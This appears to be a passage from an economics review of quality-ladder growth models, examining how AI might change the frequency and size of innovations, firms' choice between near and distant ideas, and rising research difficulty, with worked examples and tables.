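| Ten times the draws | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.0% | Quality 1.78 times as high |
| X doubles | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.0% | Quality twice as high |
| θ falls from 4 to 3 | Depends on A/X | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.3% | Growth a third faster |

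AI could plausibly provide more draws through faster experiments and better draws through better predictions. It is less clear how AI could lower θ, which describes the ideas themselves rather than the people or machines looking for them. To do so, AI would have to direct research toward a different set of ideas, in which outstanding ones are less rare.

### When the search keeps up with the frontier

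In the model so far, researchers search the same distribution of ideas no matter how far technology has advanced. Howitt considers this unrealistic, because people who know the best current technique look for things more advanced than anything their predecessors would have tried. For example, someone designing a music player today would start from current players rather than the gramophone.

Howitt therefore lets the worst possible draw improve along with current quality. If X = χA, where χ is a constant between 0 and 1, the innovation frequency becomes

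I = aRχ^θ.

Current quality has dropped out, so the frequency no longer falls as technology improves. A fixed number of researchers can sustain growth forever.

Suppose that χ = 0.5 and θ = 4, so that one draw in 16 succeeds. With 0.64 draws a year, a ladder has 0.04 innovations a year and grows by 1.0%, as before. Making ten times as many draws permanently raises the frequency to 0.40 and growth to 10%. Immediately after the change, this ladder has the same frequency and growth as the one in the earlier example. Five years later, it still has 0.40 innovations a year, while the other ladder's frequency has fallen to 0.15.

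Howitt's assumption is strong because X must keep pace with A exactly. If X rose any faster than A, even a constant amount of research would make growth accelerate. His version also implies that growth should rise in proportion to research input, but American research employment grew for decades without such a rise. Partial learning is easier to reconcile with this history. If a 10% rise in quality raises X by about 5%, research becomes harder more slowly than in Kortum's model, and long-run growth with θ = 4 is n/2 instead of n/4. That is 2% a year in the example, but sustaining this rate still requires research input to keep growing.

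### The fishermen and the pond

Aghion and colleagues use fishing out as an argument against explosive growth. They distinguish it from the burden of knowledge, the growing amount people must learn before they can add to a field. An AI system might escape that burden because it can absorb far more existing knowledge than any person, but it would face the same shortage of undiscovered good ideas. In their metaphor, AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but it "wouldn't change what is in the pond". The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* repeats the line as a reason even a superintelligence might run out of ideas.

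Kortum's model supports part of this argument. If X and θ are fixed, a one-time improvement in researchers' productivity cannot raise long-run growth. It can still raise the level of quality enormously, because a Pareto distribution has no upper limit and there are always better ideas to find. A millionfold increase in draws would eventually make quality about 4 times as high with θ = 10, 32 times as high with θ = 4, and 140 times as high with θ = 2.8. Research input can also grow faster, since n includes the work of machines. With θ = 4 and the distribution of ideas unchanged, effective research input that grew by 20% a year instead of 4% would raise long-run growth from 1% to 5%.

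Many ideas become reachable only after others, which the fishing metaphor also leaves out. Charles Jones keeps his distribution of recipes fixed, but points out that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. An AI system that found missing ingredients sooner would make new recipes reachable without changing which recipes are possible. Aghion and colleagues suggest that if machines took over imitating existing technology, researchers could concentrate on new product lines, and ideas might become easier to find overall.

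A small area of newly reachable ideas can matter a great deal. Suppose that 99% of draws come from familiar ideas with θ = 4, and 1% from a new area with the same X but θ = 3. When current quality is ten times X, the new area accounts for about 9% of innovations. At 100 times X it accounts for half, and at 1,000 times X for about 91%. Long-run growth moves from n/4 toward n/3, even though the familiar ideas have not improved. The reply to Aghion and his co-authors therefore requires AI to open up areas where outstanding ideas are more common. If the new areas have the same tail index as the old ones, opening them once only adds to the number of useful draws, which again affects the level and not the long-run growth rate.

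Better prediction does not guarantee access to such areas. *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, models AI that predicts which combinations of existing knowledge are most promising. The model has separate parameters for how much knowledge a researcher can reach and for fishing out, so AI can improve access while the remaining ideas still become harder to find. A system trained on past successes might steer researchers back to the areas they know best.

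In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can also affect the supply of ideas by crowding into one area. They analyze 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025, treating each noun in the abstracts as an idea and counting it as active once it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom, and the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, each raised the number of active ideas that the field could support. Each time, the number of active ideas later fell below the new limit, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Over the whole period, 54% of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI. They conclude that each breakthrough draws people away from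 the varied work that the next one would have to combine.

Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and a field may use fewer of them because its vocabulary has settled. The study also does not measure how much any of these ideas improved a technique, so it cannot show whether innovations became smaller or rarer. The concern about crowding still applies to Kortum's model, which assumes that draws are independent. A thousand laboratories that follow the same AI system's advice and test nearly the same candidate have made little more than one draw. AI could then increase the number of experiments far more than the innovation frequency.

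## How firms choose between frequent small steps and rare large ones

In Kortum's model, researchers draw ideas at random, but real firms decide how ambitious a project should be before they start it. A battery maker can work on a slightly better casing, which will probably succeed but add little, or on a new chemistry, which will probably fail but would add a lot if it worked. Bazzichi and colleagues build this choice into a quality ladder. In their model, this one decision, which AI can change, determines both the frequency and the size of innovations.

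### Near and distant ideas

Every innovation in the model combines two existing ideas. Thomas Edison, for example, described home lighting as a combination of his electric lamp and the network that supplied houses with gas. Some pairs of ideas are farther apart than others, and a firm chooses the distance, d, between the two ideas it tries to combine. Researchers could estimate these distances from patent citations or from the similarity of scientific texts.

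Distant ideas are harder to combine, so the chance of success falls as d rises. The distant combinations that do succeed are more radical, so the step factor γ rises with d, though by less and less. (In the paper itself, Q is the step factor and γ is only the gain, so a 10% improvement is γ = 0.10.)

A successful innovation that connects distant fields also creates opportunities for other firms. For example, researchers created econophysics by applying methods from physics to financial markets. Because econophysics lies between physics and economics, it shortens the path between many ideas in the two fields. Later firms can use these shorter paths without having funded the research that created them.

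### The firm's choice

A successful innovator earns a profit proportional to the new quality of the product until a rival displaces it. In the October 2026 version of the paper, a firm keeps raising d until

h = b + (u/e) × I/(r + I).

The quality gain, h, is the percentage by which a small increase in distance raises γ. The discovery penalty, b, is the percentage by which the same increase lowers the chance of success. The rest of the formula is the replacement penalty. A more distant success gives the next firms u percent more opportunities, so one of them displaces the innovator sooner.

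How much sooner innovations arrive depends on crowding, e, the percentage by which each firm's chance of success falls when the number of research firms rises by 1%. If e is 0.5, it takes 2% more firms to offset a 1% increase in opportunities, and innovations become 2% more frequent. At an interest rate, r, of 5% and an innovation frequency, I, of 0.2, I/(r + I) is 0.8, so this 2% increase reduces the value of the innovator's monopoly by 1.6%.

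Suppose a slightly more distant project would raise quality by 3%, lower the chance of success by 1% and give rivals 1% more opportunities. The firm gains 3% from the higher quality, but loses 1% from the lower chance of success and 1.6% from the rivals' extra opportunities. The gain exceeds the total loss of 2.6%, so the firm should choose the more distant project. If the quality gain were only 2%, it should keep the closer one.

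Here, a shorter monopoly cuts the value of a small improvement and a large one by the same percentage, so fast replacement alone does not make firms prefer small, safe steps. Firms hold back from large improvements only because a large improvement brings its own replacement sooner.

The replacement penalty also has a ceiling, because I/(r + I) can never exceed 1. On a ladder with one innovation every five years, it is already 0.8, so it can rise by at most a quarter however often rivals innovate, provided that u and e stay the same. On a ladder with one innovation every 50 years, it could rise to nearly 3.5 times its current level. Competition from AI-equipped rivals is therefore a bigger threat to large steps in industries where leaders now stay on top for decades.

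### Automation, distance and growth

Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI helps most with distant combinations, because it gives firms access to fields outside their own expertise. As AI takes over more tasks, the discovery penalty falls and firms try more distant combinations. But AI also raises every firm's chance of success and makes attempts cheaper, so more firms enter. Innovations then become more frequent, which raises the replacement penalty and pushes firms back toward nearer combinations.

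If a distant success opens no extra opportunities for rivals, u is zero and there is no replacement penalty. Automation then never shortens the distance, no matter how many firms enter.

The paper's growth formula is again g = I ln γ, with both terms now depending on the distance that firms choose. Automation changes growth in three ways:

- It raises the chance of success at any given distance, which raises I.
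- It brings in more research firms, which also raises I, though crowding offsets part of the gain.
- It changes the distance, which moves ln γ in the same direction. A shorter distance makes each attempt more likely to succeed but leaves fewer openings for the next firms, so I can move either way.

Growth can be faster even when innovations are smaller. If innovations become 20% more frequent while the typical improvement shrinks from 10% to 9%, the growth rate rises by 8.5%.

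In the baseline simulation, firms attempt the largest steps when AI does about 80% of the tasks. Beyond that point, steps get smaller, but growth keeps rising because innovations arrive more often. In an alternative simulation, step size peaks when AI does about 25% of the tasks, and growth peaks at about 70%. Beyond 70%, the shrinking steps reduce growth by more than any rise in frequency adds.

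The parameter values in these simulations are illustrative, so the 80% and the 25% are not forecasts. The rise and fall of distance is more robust than the location of the peak. It holds under most of the changes that Bazzichi and his co-authors make to one parameter at a time, except that distance does not fall if distant successes create no extra opportunities or if crowding is severe.

They also test what happens as AI's price changes. AI does half of the tasks and initially costs a fifth as much as people would. If that ratio falls to a tenth as knowledge accumulates, an attempt becomes about 29% cheaper. Firms then choose nearer combinations than they would if the ratio stayed constant, but more firms enter and growth is faster. If AI instead becomes as expensive as people, fewer firms compete, each chooses more distant combinations, and growth slows. In these simulations, the frequency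 of innovation matters more for growth than its size.

### Too many small steps

Growth could still be faster if firms pursued larger, less frequent innovations. Bazzichi and colleagues find that private research is too incremental when ln γ is less than 1, that is, when each improvement is smaller than 172%.

A larger step raises growth by a greater percentage than it raises the firm's profit. Profit is proportional to γ, so a 1% increase in γ raises it by 1%. Growth is proportional to ln γ, and at γ = 1.10 the same increase raises ln γ by about 10.5%. At the distance where a firm no longer gains from aiming higher, the economy would therefore still gain if all firms did so. The openings that a distant success creates widen this gap between the firm's interest and the economy's, because they raise growth but harm the innovator.

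The table below illustrates this with γ = 1 + √d, one of the shapes the model allows, and a discovery penalty that makes 10% steps best for a firm whose profit is proportional to quality. The number of research firms is constant, and the replacement penalty is zero. The last two columns give the value of an attempt under two assumptions about profit, with the value at a 10% step set to 100.

| Size of step | Innovations per year (I) | Growth per year | Value if profit is proportional to quality | Value if the old version limits the price |
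|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 1.0% | 99 | 54 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 1.9% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 3.2% | 95 | 160 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 3.6% | 82 | 176 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 3.4% | 64 | 159 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 2.7% | 46 | 123 |

Growth is highest with steps of about 31%, about three times the 10% that the firm would choose. If AI halved the discovery penalty, the firm would choose steps of about 19% instead. Innovation frequency would barely change, at 0.19, because firms would use the lower penalty to attempt larger steps. Growth would rise from 1.9% to 3.3%, almost entirely because of the larger steps.

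The argument holds only if the number of research firms is fixed. If firms were free to enter, larger steps would attract more firms. Growth would rise further, but the new firms would hire people who could have been making goods, so faster growth would not necessarily leave everyone better off. The limit of 172% comes from measuring growth in logarithms. If output is instead proportional to average quality, as the Nobel committee assumes, the same reasoning implies that private research is too incremental at any step size.

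The pricing assumption matters much more. Making profit proportional to quality is reasonable when an innovation is so large that the old version no longer competes with it, but this is unlikely for a 10% improvement. The last column of the table instead uses Grossman and Helpman's rule, under which the old version limits what the leader can charge. The firm's best step is then 29%, almost the same as the 31% that maximizes growth. For small innovations, the finding that firms choose too small a step therefore depends largely on the assumption that they can ignore the old version when setting prices.

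### Why the predicted collapse disappeared

The March 2026 version of the same paper instead predicted that, under full automation, firms would combine only ideas at zero distance and knowledge would stop growing.

This followed from a formula for AI's power in research. If AI performs a share s of the tasks and has productivity m, its power is

m^φ × s^κ × (1 − s)^(1−κ),

where φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. Without rivals, the best distance is proportional to this power. If κ is 0.5, power peaks when AI does half of the tasks. At 99% automation it is a fifth of its peak, and at 100% it is zero.

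Bazzichi and colleagues gave two reasons for this shape. AI may work best in fields that already have plenty of data, which they call the streetlight effect, and firms with similar AI systems may all pursue the same suggestions. Both could plausibly cause some loss of originality, but neither implies that the last 1% of human work is indispensable. The formula also makes power zero when AI does none of the tasks, which implies that firms without AI cannot combine distant ideas, even though Edison did so without it.

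The October version no longer assumes that AI's power falls at high levels of automation, so the collapse no longer occurs. Distance can still fall because of rivals, but not because AI gets worse at research.

The two versions also differ on how a falling AI price affects growth. It shortens distances in both, but growth slows in the March version and speeds up in the October version. In the March model, each period lasts until the next successful innovation, so growth per period depends only on the size of the step and doesn't reflect how often innovations occur. Growth per year would also include the effect of more frequent innovations.

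### AI that fills gaps between known answers

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) studies the same choice without a quality ladder. He adapts the model in *A Quest for Knowledge*, by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, in which questions lie along a line and neighboring questions tend to have similar answers. A doctor who knows how a drug works at 10 mg and at 50 mg can make a fair guess about 30 mg, but not about 100 mg. Scientists choose how far from known answers to work and what chance of success to aim for. The farther they work from known answers, the more effort they need for the same chance of success.

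In this model, AI perfectly answers every question between two known points if the points are no further apart than its range. It cannot help with questions beyond the known points. Decision-makers such as doctors use the AI, and scientists take this into account when they choose projects.

Suppose that, without AI, testing a dose d mg above the highest known one is worth d − d²/120. The subtraction reflects the doctors' poorer guesses about the doses in between. If research costs almost nothing, the best test is 60 mg higher and is worth 30. When AI can fill the gap, doctors no longer have to guess, and the test is worth the full d. The scientist's response depends on the AI's range:

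- With a range of 20 mg, using the AI would be worth only 20. The scientist ignores it and still tests 60 mg higher.
- With a range of 40 mg, using the AI is worth 40, so the scientist cuts back from 60 mg to 40 mg.
- With a range of 80 mg, the scientist goes 80 mg higher.

Moderately capable AI therefore makes research less ambitious, and very capable AI makes it more ambitious. Ambition falls only if research is cheap enough. Gans thinks this condition probably holds in drug development, where research is costly but not prohibitively so.

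Scientists who use the AI also choose a higher chance of success than they would without it, because each milligram they cover is worth more. In quality-ladder terms, moderately capable AI makes successes more frequent but smaller, while very capable AI makes them more frequent and larger.

Like Bazzichi's firms, scientists without AI aim too close to what they know, but they do so because they ignore how a distant discovery would help later researchers. Once the AI's range is wide enough, a scientist and a planner who cares about future research would both choose a distance equal to that range. The chance of success remains too low, so Gans suggests that funders pay for better equipment, larger teams and longer projects.

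He still sees value in occasional leaps beyond the AI's range. If that range is 40 mg, the AI cannot fill the gap left by a test 72 mg above the highest known dose. One more test at the midpoint splits the gap into two of 36 mg, and the AI can fill both.

A sharp cutoff between perfect answers and no answers is unrealistic, but Gans argues that a gradual decline in accuracy would only smooth the transitions. The assumption that AI cannot extrapolate beyond known points matters more. If AI could predict the effect of 100 mg from tests at 10 mg and 50 mg, scientists would have no reason to match the size of their steps to its range.

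The current version of the paper also considers AI that scientists use themselves, which is closer to automated research. Gans finds that this kind of AI lowers the cost of work in established fields and so encourages scientists to consolidate what is known. It favors smaller steps throughout, with no later shift toward more ambitious work.

*Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) extends the analysis to the whole economy. The June 2025 version concluded that AI with broad coverage encourages exploration and speeds up long-run growth. The current version keeps the link between broad coverage and exploration but reverses the effect on growth. In its model, research is more productive where known points lie close together. Exploration spreads them out, which slows growth even though AI directly raises productivity. AI with a modest range encourages incremental research, which raises growth when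 ideas are getting harder to find.

### AI that filters what people read

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, divide the work differently. AI condenses existing knowledge, and people recombine what is left into new ideas. Research productivity is highest when an intermediate amount of knowledge reaches people, because with too little they have few ideas to combine and with too much they cannot take it in.

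AI may discard useful knowledge. Engineers designed certain groove patterns for space shuttle runways, and road builders later used them to give cars a better grip on wet highways. A system that selected only knowledge about roads might have left these patterns out.

Faster AI progress makes research more productive when the knowledge that reaches people is either very scarce or very abundant. Mi and colleagues call the range in between the AI trap. In that range, people could still use more knowledge, but faster AI progress reduces the amount they receive, and each researcher achieves less.

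Despite its name, the trap does not reduce long-run growth. In their model,

g = (yearly growth of AI technology)/ν,

where ν is the percentage by which the stock of knowledge grows when technology improves by 1%. The amount of knowledge reaching people stays steady only if AI improves as fast as the stock grows, and this fixes the growth rate. With ν = 1, raising AI's yearly improvement from 1% to 2% doubles growth from 1% to 2%, inside the trap or outside it.

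If growth doubles while each researcher becomes 10% less productive, the share of the workforce in research has to rise to 2.2 times its original level. Mi and colleagues assume that a planner assigns people to research and that technology improves smoothly, so their model leaves out competition between firms and doesn't distinguish more frequent improvements from larger ones.

### Why the models disagree

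All three groups of economists find that more AI can push research in one direction and then in another, but their turning points are not comparable because each group varies a different feature of AI. Bazzichi and colleagues vary the share of tasks that AI performs, Gans varies the width of the gaps it can fill, and Mi and colleagues vary how fast it improves. An industry could, for example, automate most of its research with AI that fills only narrow gaps.

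A deeper disagreement is about which projects AI helps most. In Bazzichi's model, AI lengthens steps only because it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage for distant combinations than for near ones. If it raised both by the same percentage, the discovery penalty would stay the same and firms would have no reason to aim further. If it helped most where data are plentiful, as the streetlight effect suggests, the penalty would rise and firms would choose smaller steps from the start. Gans finds something similar for AI that scientists use themselves.

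The models also differ on how a distant success affects later research. In Bazzichi's model, it shortens the path to later discoveries, so larger steps now help make future innovations more frequent. In the current version of *Growth in AI Knowledge*, exploration spreads knowledge more thinly, and later research becomes less productive. Both can happen. A new field such as econophysics connects two old ones, while a single result far from existing knowledge may be of little use until other researchers have filled the gap.

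## Rising research difficulty along a ladder

In Bazzichi's model, larger steps raise growth for as long as firms keep taking them. On many ladders, though, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the effect of larger steps depends on how much difficulty they add. If a 50% improvement adds no more difficulty than a 25% improvement, firms that take the larger steps raise growth permanently. If it adds about twice as much, growth stays the same but comes from fewer, larger improvements.

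Research difficulty depends on the number of steps in Segerstrom's 1998 model and on the quality reached in Li's *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects: Comment* (1998). Both build on Grossman and Helpman's economy of many ladders, with a population growing at rate n. In both, the innovation frequency on each ladder is I = aR/D.

### When difficulty depends on the number of steps

In Segerstrom's model, difficulty D grows at the rate μI, so each expected innovation adds μ to log difficulty. With μ = 0.223, each innovation, whether a 5% improvement or a doubling, makes the next one 25% harder on average.

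In the long run, a constant share of the population does research, so research input R grows at the rate n. The frequency aR/D stays constant only if D grows at that rate too. Therefore μI = n, which gives

I = n/μ and g = (n/μ) ln γ.

Steger (2003), in *The Segerstrom Model*, states the same growth formula. As in Kortum's model, research productivity, a, does not affect long-run growth.

Suppose that n = 1%, γ = 1.25 and μ = 0.223. Each ladder then has 0.045 innovations a year, or one every 22 years, and quality grows by 1.0% a year. If γ rises to 1.5, innovations arrive just as often, because step size does not affect D. Growth rises immediately to 1.8% a year and stays there.

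### When difficulty depends on quality

Li replaces Segerstrom's index with

D = (quality of the next version)^ε / Q^φ,

where Q is the average of quality^ε across all ladders. The parameter ε measures how strongly demand responds to quality. If a product becomes 1% better and its price stays the same, buyers purchase ε% more of it. Segerstrom, like Grossman and Helpman, has ε = 0. The parameter φ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures knowledge spillovers. When Q rises by 1%, research on every ladder becomes φ% easier.

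For convenience, the model uses the same ε for demand and for difficulty. As a product improves, its profitability and the difficulty of improving it further then rise by the same percentage, so research is equally attractive on every ladder.

Each innovation multiplies quality^ε on its ladder by γ^ε, so Q grows at the rate I(γ^ε − 1). Average difficulty is proportional to Q/Q^φ, or Q^(1−φ), and therefore grows at (1 − φ)(γ^ε − 1)I. Setting this equal to n gives

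I = n / ((1 − φ)(γ^ε − 1)).

Living standards are proportional to Q^(1/ε), so

g = I(γ^ε − 1)/ε = n / (ε(1 − φ)).

The step factor has dropped out of the growth rate. Larger steps come less often, by exactly enough to leave long-run growth unchanged.

Growth here differs from I ln γ because buyers shift toward the products that have improved most. It equals I(γ − 1) when ε = 1, as in the Nobel committee's version, and approaches I ln γ as ε approaches zero.

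With ε = 2 and φ = 0.5, Li's model also produces growth of 1.0% a year from 25% steps.

| | Segerstrom | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty depends on | Number of steps | Quality reached |
| Average wait with 25% steps | 22 years | 28 years |
| Growth with 25% steps | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Average wait with 50% steps | 22 years | 63 years |
| Long-run growth with 50% steps | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| One-time gain from 50% steps | – | 54% |

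The one-time gain arises because larger steps yield more improvement per unit of research. Each step raises quality^ε by a fraction γ^ε − 1 and requires research proportional to γ^ε. When steps grow from 25% to 50%, the ratio of γ^ε − 1 to γ^ε rises from 0.36 to 0.56. Growth therefore rises to 1.5% at first, then drifts back to 1.0%, leaving living standards 54% higher than with 25% steps.

This calculation keeps the share of people in research fixed, but larger steps also draw more people into research, as in Grossman and Helpman's model. If people discount the future at 4% a year, Li's formulas imply that the research share rises from 14% to 21%. Product quality, measured by Q^(1/ε), then ends up 2.4 times as high, compared with 1.5 times when the share is fixed, but growth still returns to 1.0%.

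These results change the effect of a firm's choice between near and distant ideas. Segerstrom suggested that letting firms choose γ would make long-run growth depend on their decisions. Li replies that, in his model, their choice would affect how often innovations arrive but not the long-run growth of living standards. If AI led firms to combine more distant ideas, it would therefore change the long-run growth rate in Segerstrom's model but only the level of living standards in Li's.

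Li's results require incomplete spillovers between ladders, because rising difficulty alone does not make growth depend on n. If φ were 1, knowledge from other ladders would make research easier as fast as higher quality made it harder. A constant number of researchers could then sustain growth, and doubling that number would double the growth rate.

### Does failure make research harder?

Li also objects that Segerstrom's index, D, rises even when research fails. D grows at the rate μI, and I depends on how much research firms do, not on whether they succeed, so the index is in effect a running total of past research.

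Suppose one ladder has five innovations in 50 years and another has none. In Segerstrom's model, research becomes 65% harder on both. Li considers this unrealistic, because failures result from a project's difficulty rather than cause it. In his model, the next step becomes 5.6 times as hard on the successful ladder. On the unsuccessful ladder it becomes 39% easier, because researchers there can use knowledge from elsewhere.

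Minniti, Parello and Segerstrom (2008), in *A Schumpeterian Growth Model with Heterogenous Firms*, defend the original assumption on the grounds that researchers start with the most promising projects and turn to less promising ones if the first ones fail. Both accounts are plausible. A drug company that has tested its hundred best molecules without success has only weaker candidates left, while a chipmaker that has just shrunk its transistors faces a harder problem because it succeeded.

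This dispute matters for individual ladders but hardly at all for average growth, because across many ladders the number of successes rises with the amount of research. For average growth, it matters more whether a large success raises the difficulty of the next one by more than a small success does.

Minniti and colleagues allow for both kinds of difficulty. Their steps vary in size, so let J be the average of γ^ε − 1. In the notation used here, their results are

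I = n / (μ + (1 − φ)J) and g = IJ/ε.

When μ = 0, these formulas reduce to Li's, and when φ = 1, the frequency is Segerstrom's n/μ. Between these extremes, larger steps raise long-run growth, but never above n/(ε(1 − φ)). If half the rise in difficulty in the example above came from the number of steps and half from their size, moving from 25% to 50% steps would raise growth from 1.0% to 1.4%, and no step size could raise it above 2.0%.

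To match population growth of 1.4%, income growth of 2% and typical price markups, Minniti and colleagues choose parameter values that imply an average improvement of 27% every 13.5 years. They set μ to zero because, for a given distribution of step sizes, only the combined effect of μ and the spillovers matters. Full spillovers and μ = 0.19 would fit the same data equally well. But if the average improvement then doubled to 54%, growth would stay at 2% in the version with μ = 0 and rise to 4% in the version with μ = 0.19. Data on growth and markups therefore cannot show which version is right. Economists would need to compare how hard research becomes after large innovations and after small ones.

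### More productive research or faster-growing research

A one-time rise in research productivity has only a level effect in both models. If AI permanently makes research ten times as productive and the share of resources in research stays the same, research difficulty rises until it offsets the whole productivity gain.

In Segerstrom's model, D has to rise tenfold. That takes 10.3 extra innovations on each ladder, which multiply quality by ten because each one raises it by 25%. In Li's model, Q^0.5 has to rise tenfold, and living standards rise tenfold with it because they are proportional to Q^0.5. In both models, growth eventually returns to 1% a year.

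The two gains are equal only because of the numbers in the example. In general, the final gain is 10^(ln γ/μ) in Segerstrom's model and 10^(1/(ε(1−φ))) in Li's. If φ were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the final gain in Li's model would be a factor of 100.

Faster growth of research input raises the long-run growth rate, as in Kortum's model. If AI systems become more numerous or more efficient every year, research input can grow by 5% a year while the population grows by 1%. Replacing n = 1% with n = 5% raises long-run growth from 1% to 5% in both models, entirely because innovations become more frequent.

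This extends the original models, in which only people do research and n is population growth. The extension also requires the price of a given amount of research to fall by about 4% a year relative to wages. Otherwise firms would not keep paying for innovations, because difficulty now grows by 5% a year while the market grows only with the population.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar comparison for research on AI itself. It treats efficiency gains as population growth for AI labor, since they increase the number of automated researchers. If AI systems become more capable but not more efficient, that number stays fixed and cannot sustain exponential growth.

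The table shows yearly growth after each change, with the research share held fixed.

| Years after the change | Research ten times as productive (both models) | 50% steps (Segerstrom) | 50% steps (Li) | Input grows by 5% a year (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
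| 100 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Long run | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The distinction between level and growth effects is little help in predicting the first few decades. For the first 33 years, growth is faster after the one-time jump in productivity than with faster-growing input, and quality stays higher for 84 years.

Steger also finds slow adjustment when firms can change how much research they do. Using plausible values for Segerstrom's model, he calculates that an economy takes about 38 years to halve a small gap between its current position and its long-run path. With a fixed research share, this would take about 69 years. Adjustment is faster when firms can change their research because they put more people into it while it is unusually productive.

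The return to normal growth may also be less smooth than the table suggests. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), population growth again determines long-run growth, and the share of resources in research mainly affects levels. But under some conditions, the innovation process produces repeated cycles instead of steady growth.

Faster input growth has a lasting effect on growth only if it continues. Suppose effective research input grows by 27% a year for a decade and by 1% a year after that. Input ends up ten times as high as it would have been with 1% growth throughout, as if productivity had jumped tenfold. Growth climbs from 1% to 7.8% during the decade and then fades back to 1%.

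### Starting a new ladder

Segerstrom and Li both keep the number of ladders fixed. In practice, firms also start new ones. Camera makers improved film cameras for decades, from simple boxes to single-lens reflex models, until few improvements were left. The digital camera then made new improvements possible in sensors, image processing and software.

New products can explain why more research has not produced faster growth. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, argues that a larger market supports a greater variety of products, such as more types of contraceptives. If each type needs its own research to keep improving, total research can rise without speeding up growth. But his explanation assumes that a constant amount of research on each product produces a constant rate of improvement, and estimates for individual products show falling research productivity.

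*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) combines new products with rising research difficulty. New firms open product lines, and established firms improve them. A line's quality rises smoothly at a rate v until, at a random moment, the firm runs out of ideas. Other products then overtake it, and the firm closes when the line's quality has fallen to 87% of the average. New lines also start at 87% of the current average, but with room to improve.

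Because quality rises smoothly, the model does not separate innovation frequency from size. With the values that Aghion and colleagues choose, growth in living standards is approximately

g = n/3 + v − 0.113(n + x),

where x is the yearly chance that a line runs out of ideas. The term n/3 is the benefit of greater variety, since the number of lines grows with the population. The last term is the cost of replacing and adding lines, because new ones start below average quality.

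These values are chosen to fit US data on establishments, such as individual shops and factories, with each one treated as a product line. The model matches growth of 2% a year, a yearly closure rate of 8.7%, an average of 18.1 employees and the size distribution of large establishments. These figures imply that 23% of improving lines run out of ideas each year. At any time, about 40% of lines are still improving, at 4.4% a year.

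Such an economy can grow without population growth. If n fell from 1% to zero, economic growth would fall only from 2.0% to 1.8%. In Segerstrom's and Li's models, it would eventually stop.

### The evidence for resetting

One of the model's two main assumptions is that new lines start at a quality that rises with the average. Without this, the gains on each line would disappear when its firm closed, and only greater variety could sustain growth. Aghion and colleagues note that newer US factories start out more productive than older ones did. They also cite an estimate that about three-quarters of US productivity growth between 2003 and 2013 came from established firms improving existing products.

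The other assumption is that opening a line always takes the same amount of labor. The number of US firms has grown roughly in line with the population, and the number of research workers per firm has been fairly stable, as this assumption predicts.

This evidence makes the assumptions reasonable, but it does not show that research becomes easier again when a new line opens. The model's close match to the data is not strong evidence either, because Aghion and colleagues adjust four parameters to match four figures. They did not target established firms' share of growth, which is 89% in the model and 60% to 75% in most empirical estimates. They attribute much of this gap to their assumption that new lines start well below average quality.

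Establishments are also a poor measure of technologies. A restaurant may close because it loses its lease, even if restaurants could still be improved. The calibration implies that a line improves for only about four years on average, far less than film cameras did. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI might exhaust a whole technology.

The model's predictions also changed between versions. In the March 2025 version, a subsidy equivalent to doubling the size of the market raises long-run growth by 0.45 percentage points. In the January 2026 version, subsidizing profits has no long-run effect on growth, because new firms enter until profits per firm return to their old level. The earlier version cites studies in which larger drug markets led to more new drugs. They show that firms respond to incentives, but not whether the effect on growth is permanent.

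### Opening lines or exhausting them

AI could lower the cost of improving existing lines, of opening new ones, or both. In this model, the rate of improvement, v, is proportional to the cost of opening a line divided by the cost of improving one. The table applies the growth formula to several changes AI might bring.

| Change | Rate of improvement (v) | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 2.0% |
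| Improving lines becomes 10% cheaper | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Opening lines becomes 10% cheaper | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Both become 10% cheaper | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Lines run out 10% faster | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Improving lines costs half as much, and lines run out twice as fast | 8.8% | 3.8% |

When opening a new line costs less, growth slows because more competitors enter. Each firm then has fewer customers and spends less on improving its product. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this result could reverse if discoveries on a new line helped other lines, which the model leaves out. A better image sensor, for example, could improve phones and medical scanners as well as cameras.

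If AI reduces both costs equally, the effect resembles a one-time rise in productivity on a fixed set of ladders. Making both kinds of research ten times as productive would create ten times as many lines. The greater variety would make living standards about 2.2 times as high, but long-run growth would still be 2.0%.

In the last row of the table, AI uses up the ideas on each line twice as fast, but growth still nearly doubles. Each line provides the same total improvement in half the time, and new firms replace exhausted lines as fast as needed. They can do this because the model has an unlimited supply of new lines, all equally costly to open.

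The result is very different if new lines are scarce. Suppose each technology allows quality to double before its ideas run out, and a successor appears only every 35 years. If firms spread the improvements over the whole period, growth is 2% a year. If AI finds them all in the first five years, growth is 14% a year for five years and then zero for 30, which still averages 2%. To raise the average, AI would have to bring forward the next technology or find one with more room for improvement.

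Opening new lines may also leave growth dependent on n. In models of this kind, research both opens lines and improves them. *Growth and scale effects* (Li, 2002) lets each activity produce knowledge that helps the other. Long-run growth then depends only on n and the strength of these spillovers, unless two conditions happen to hold exactly.

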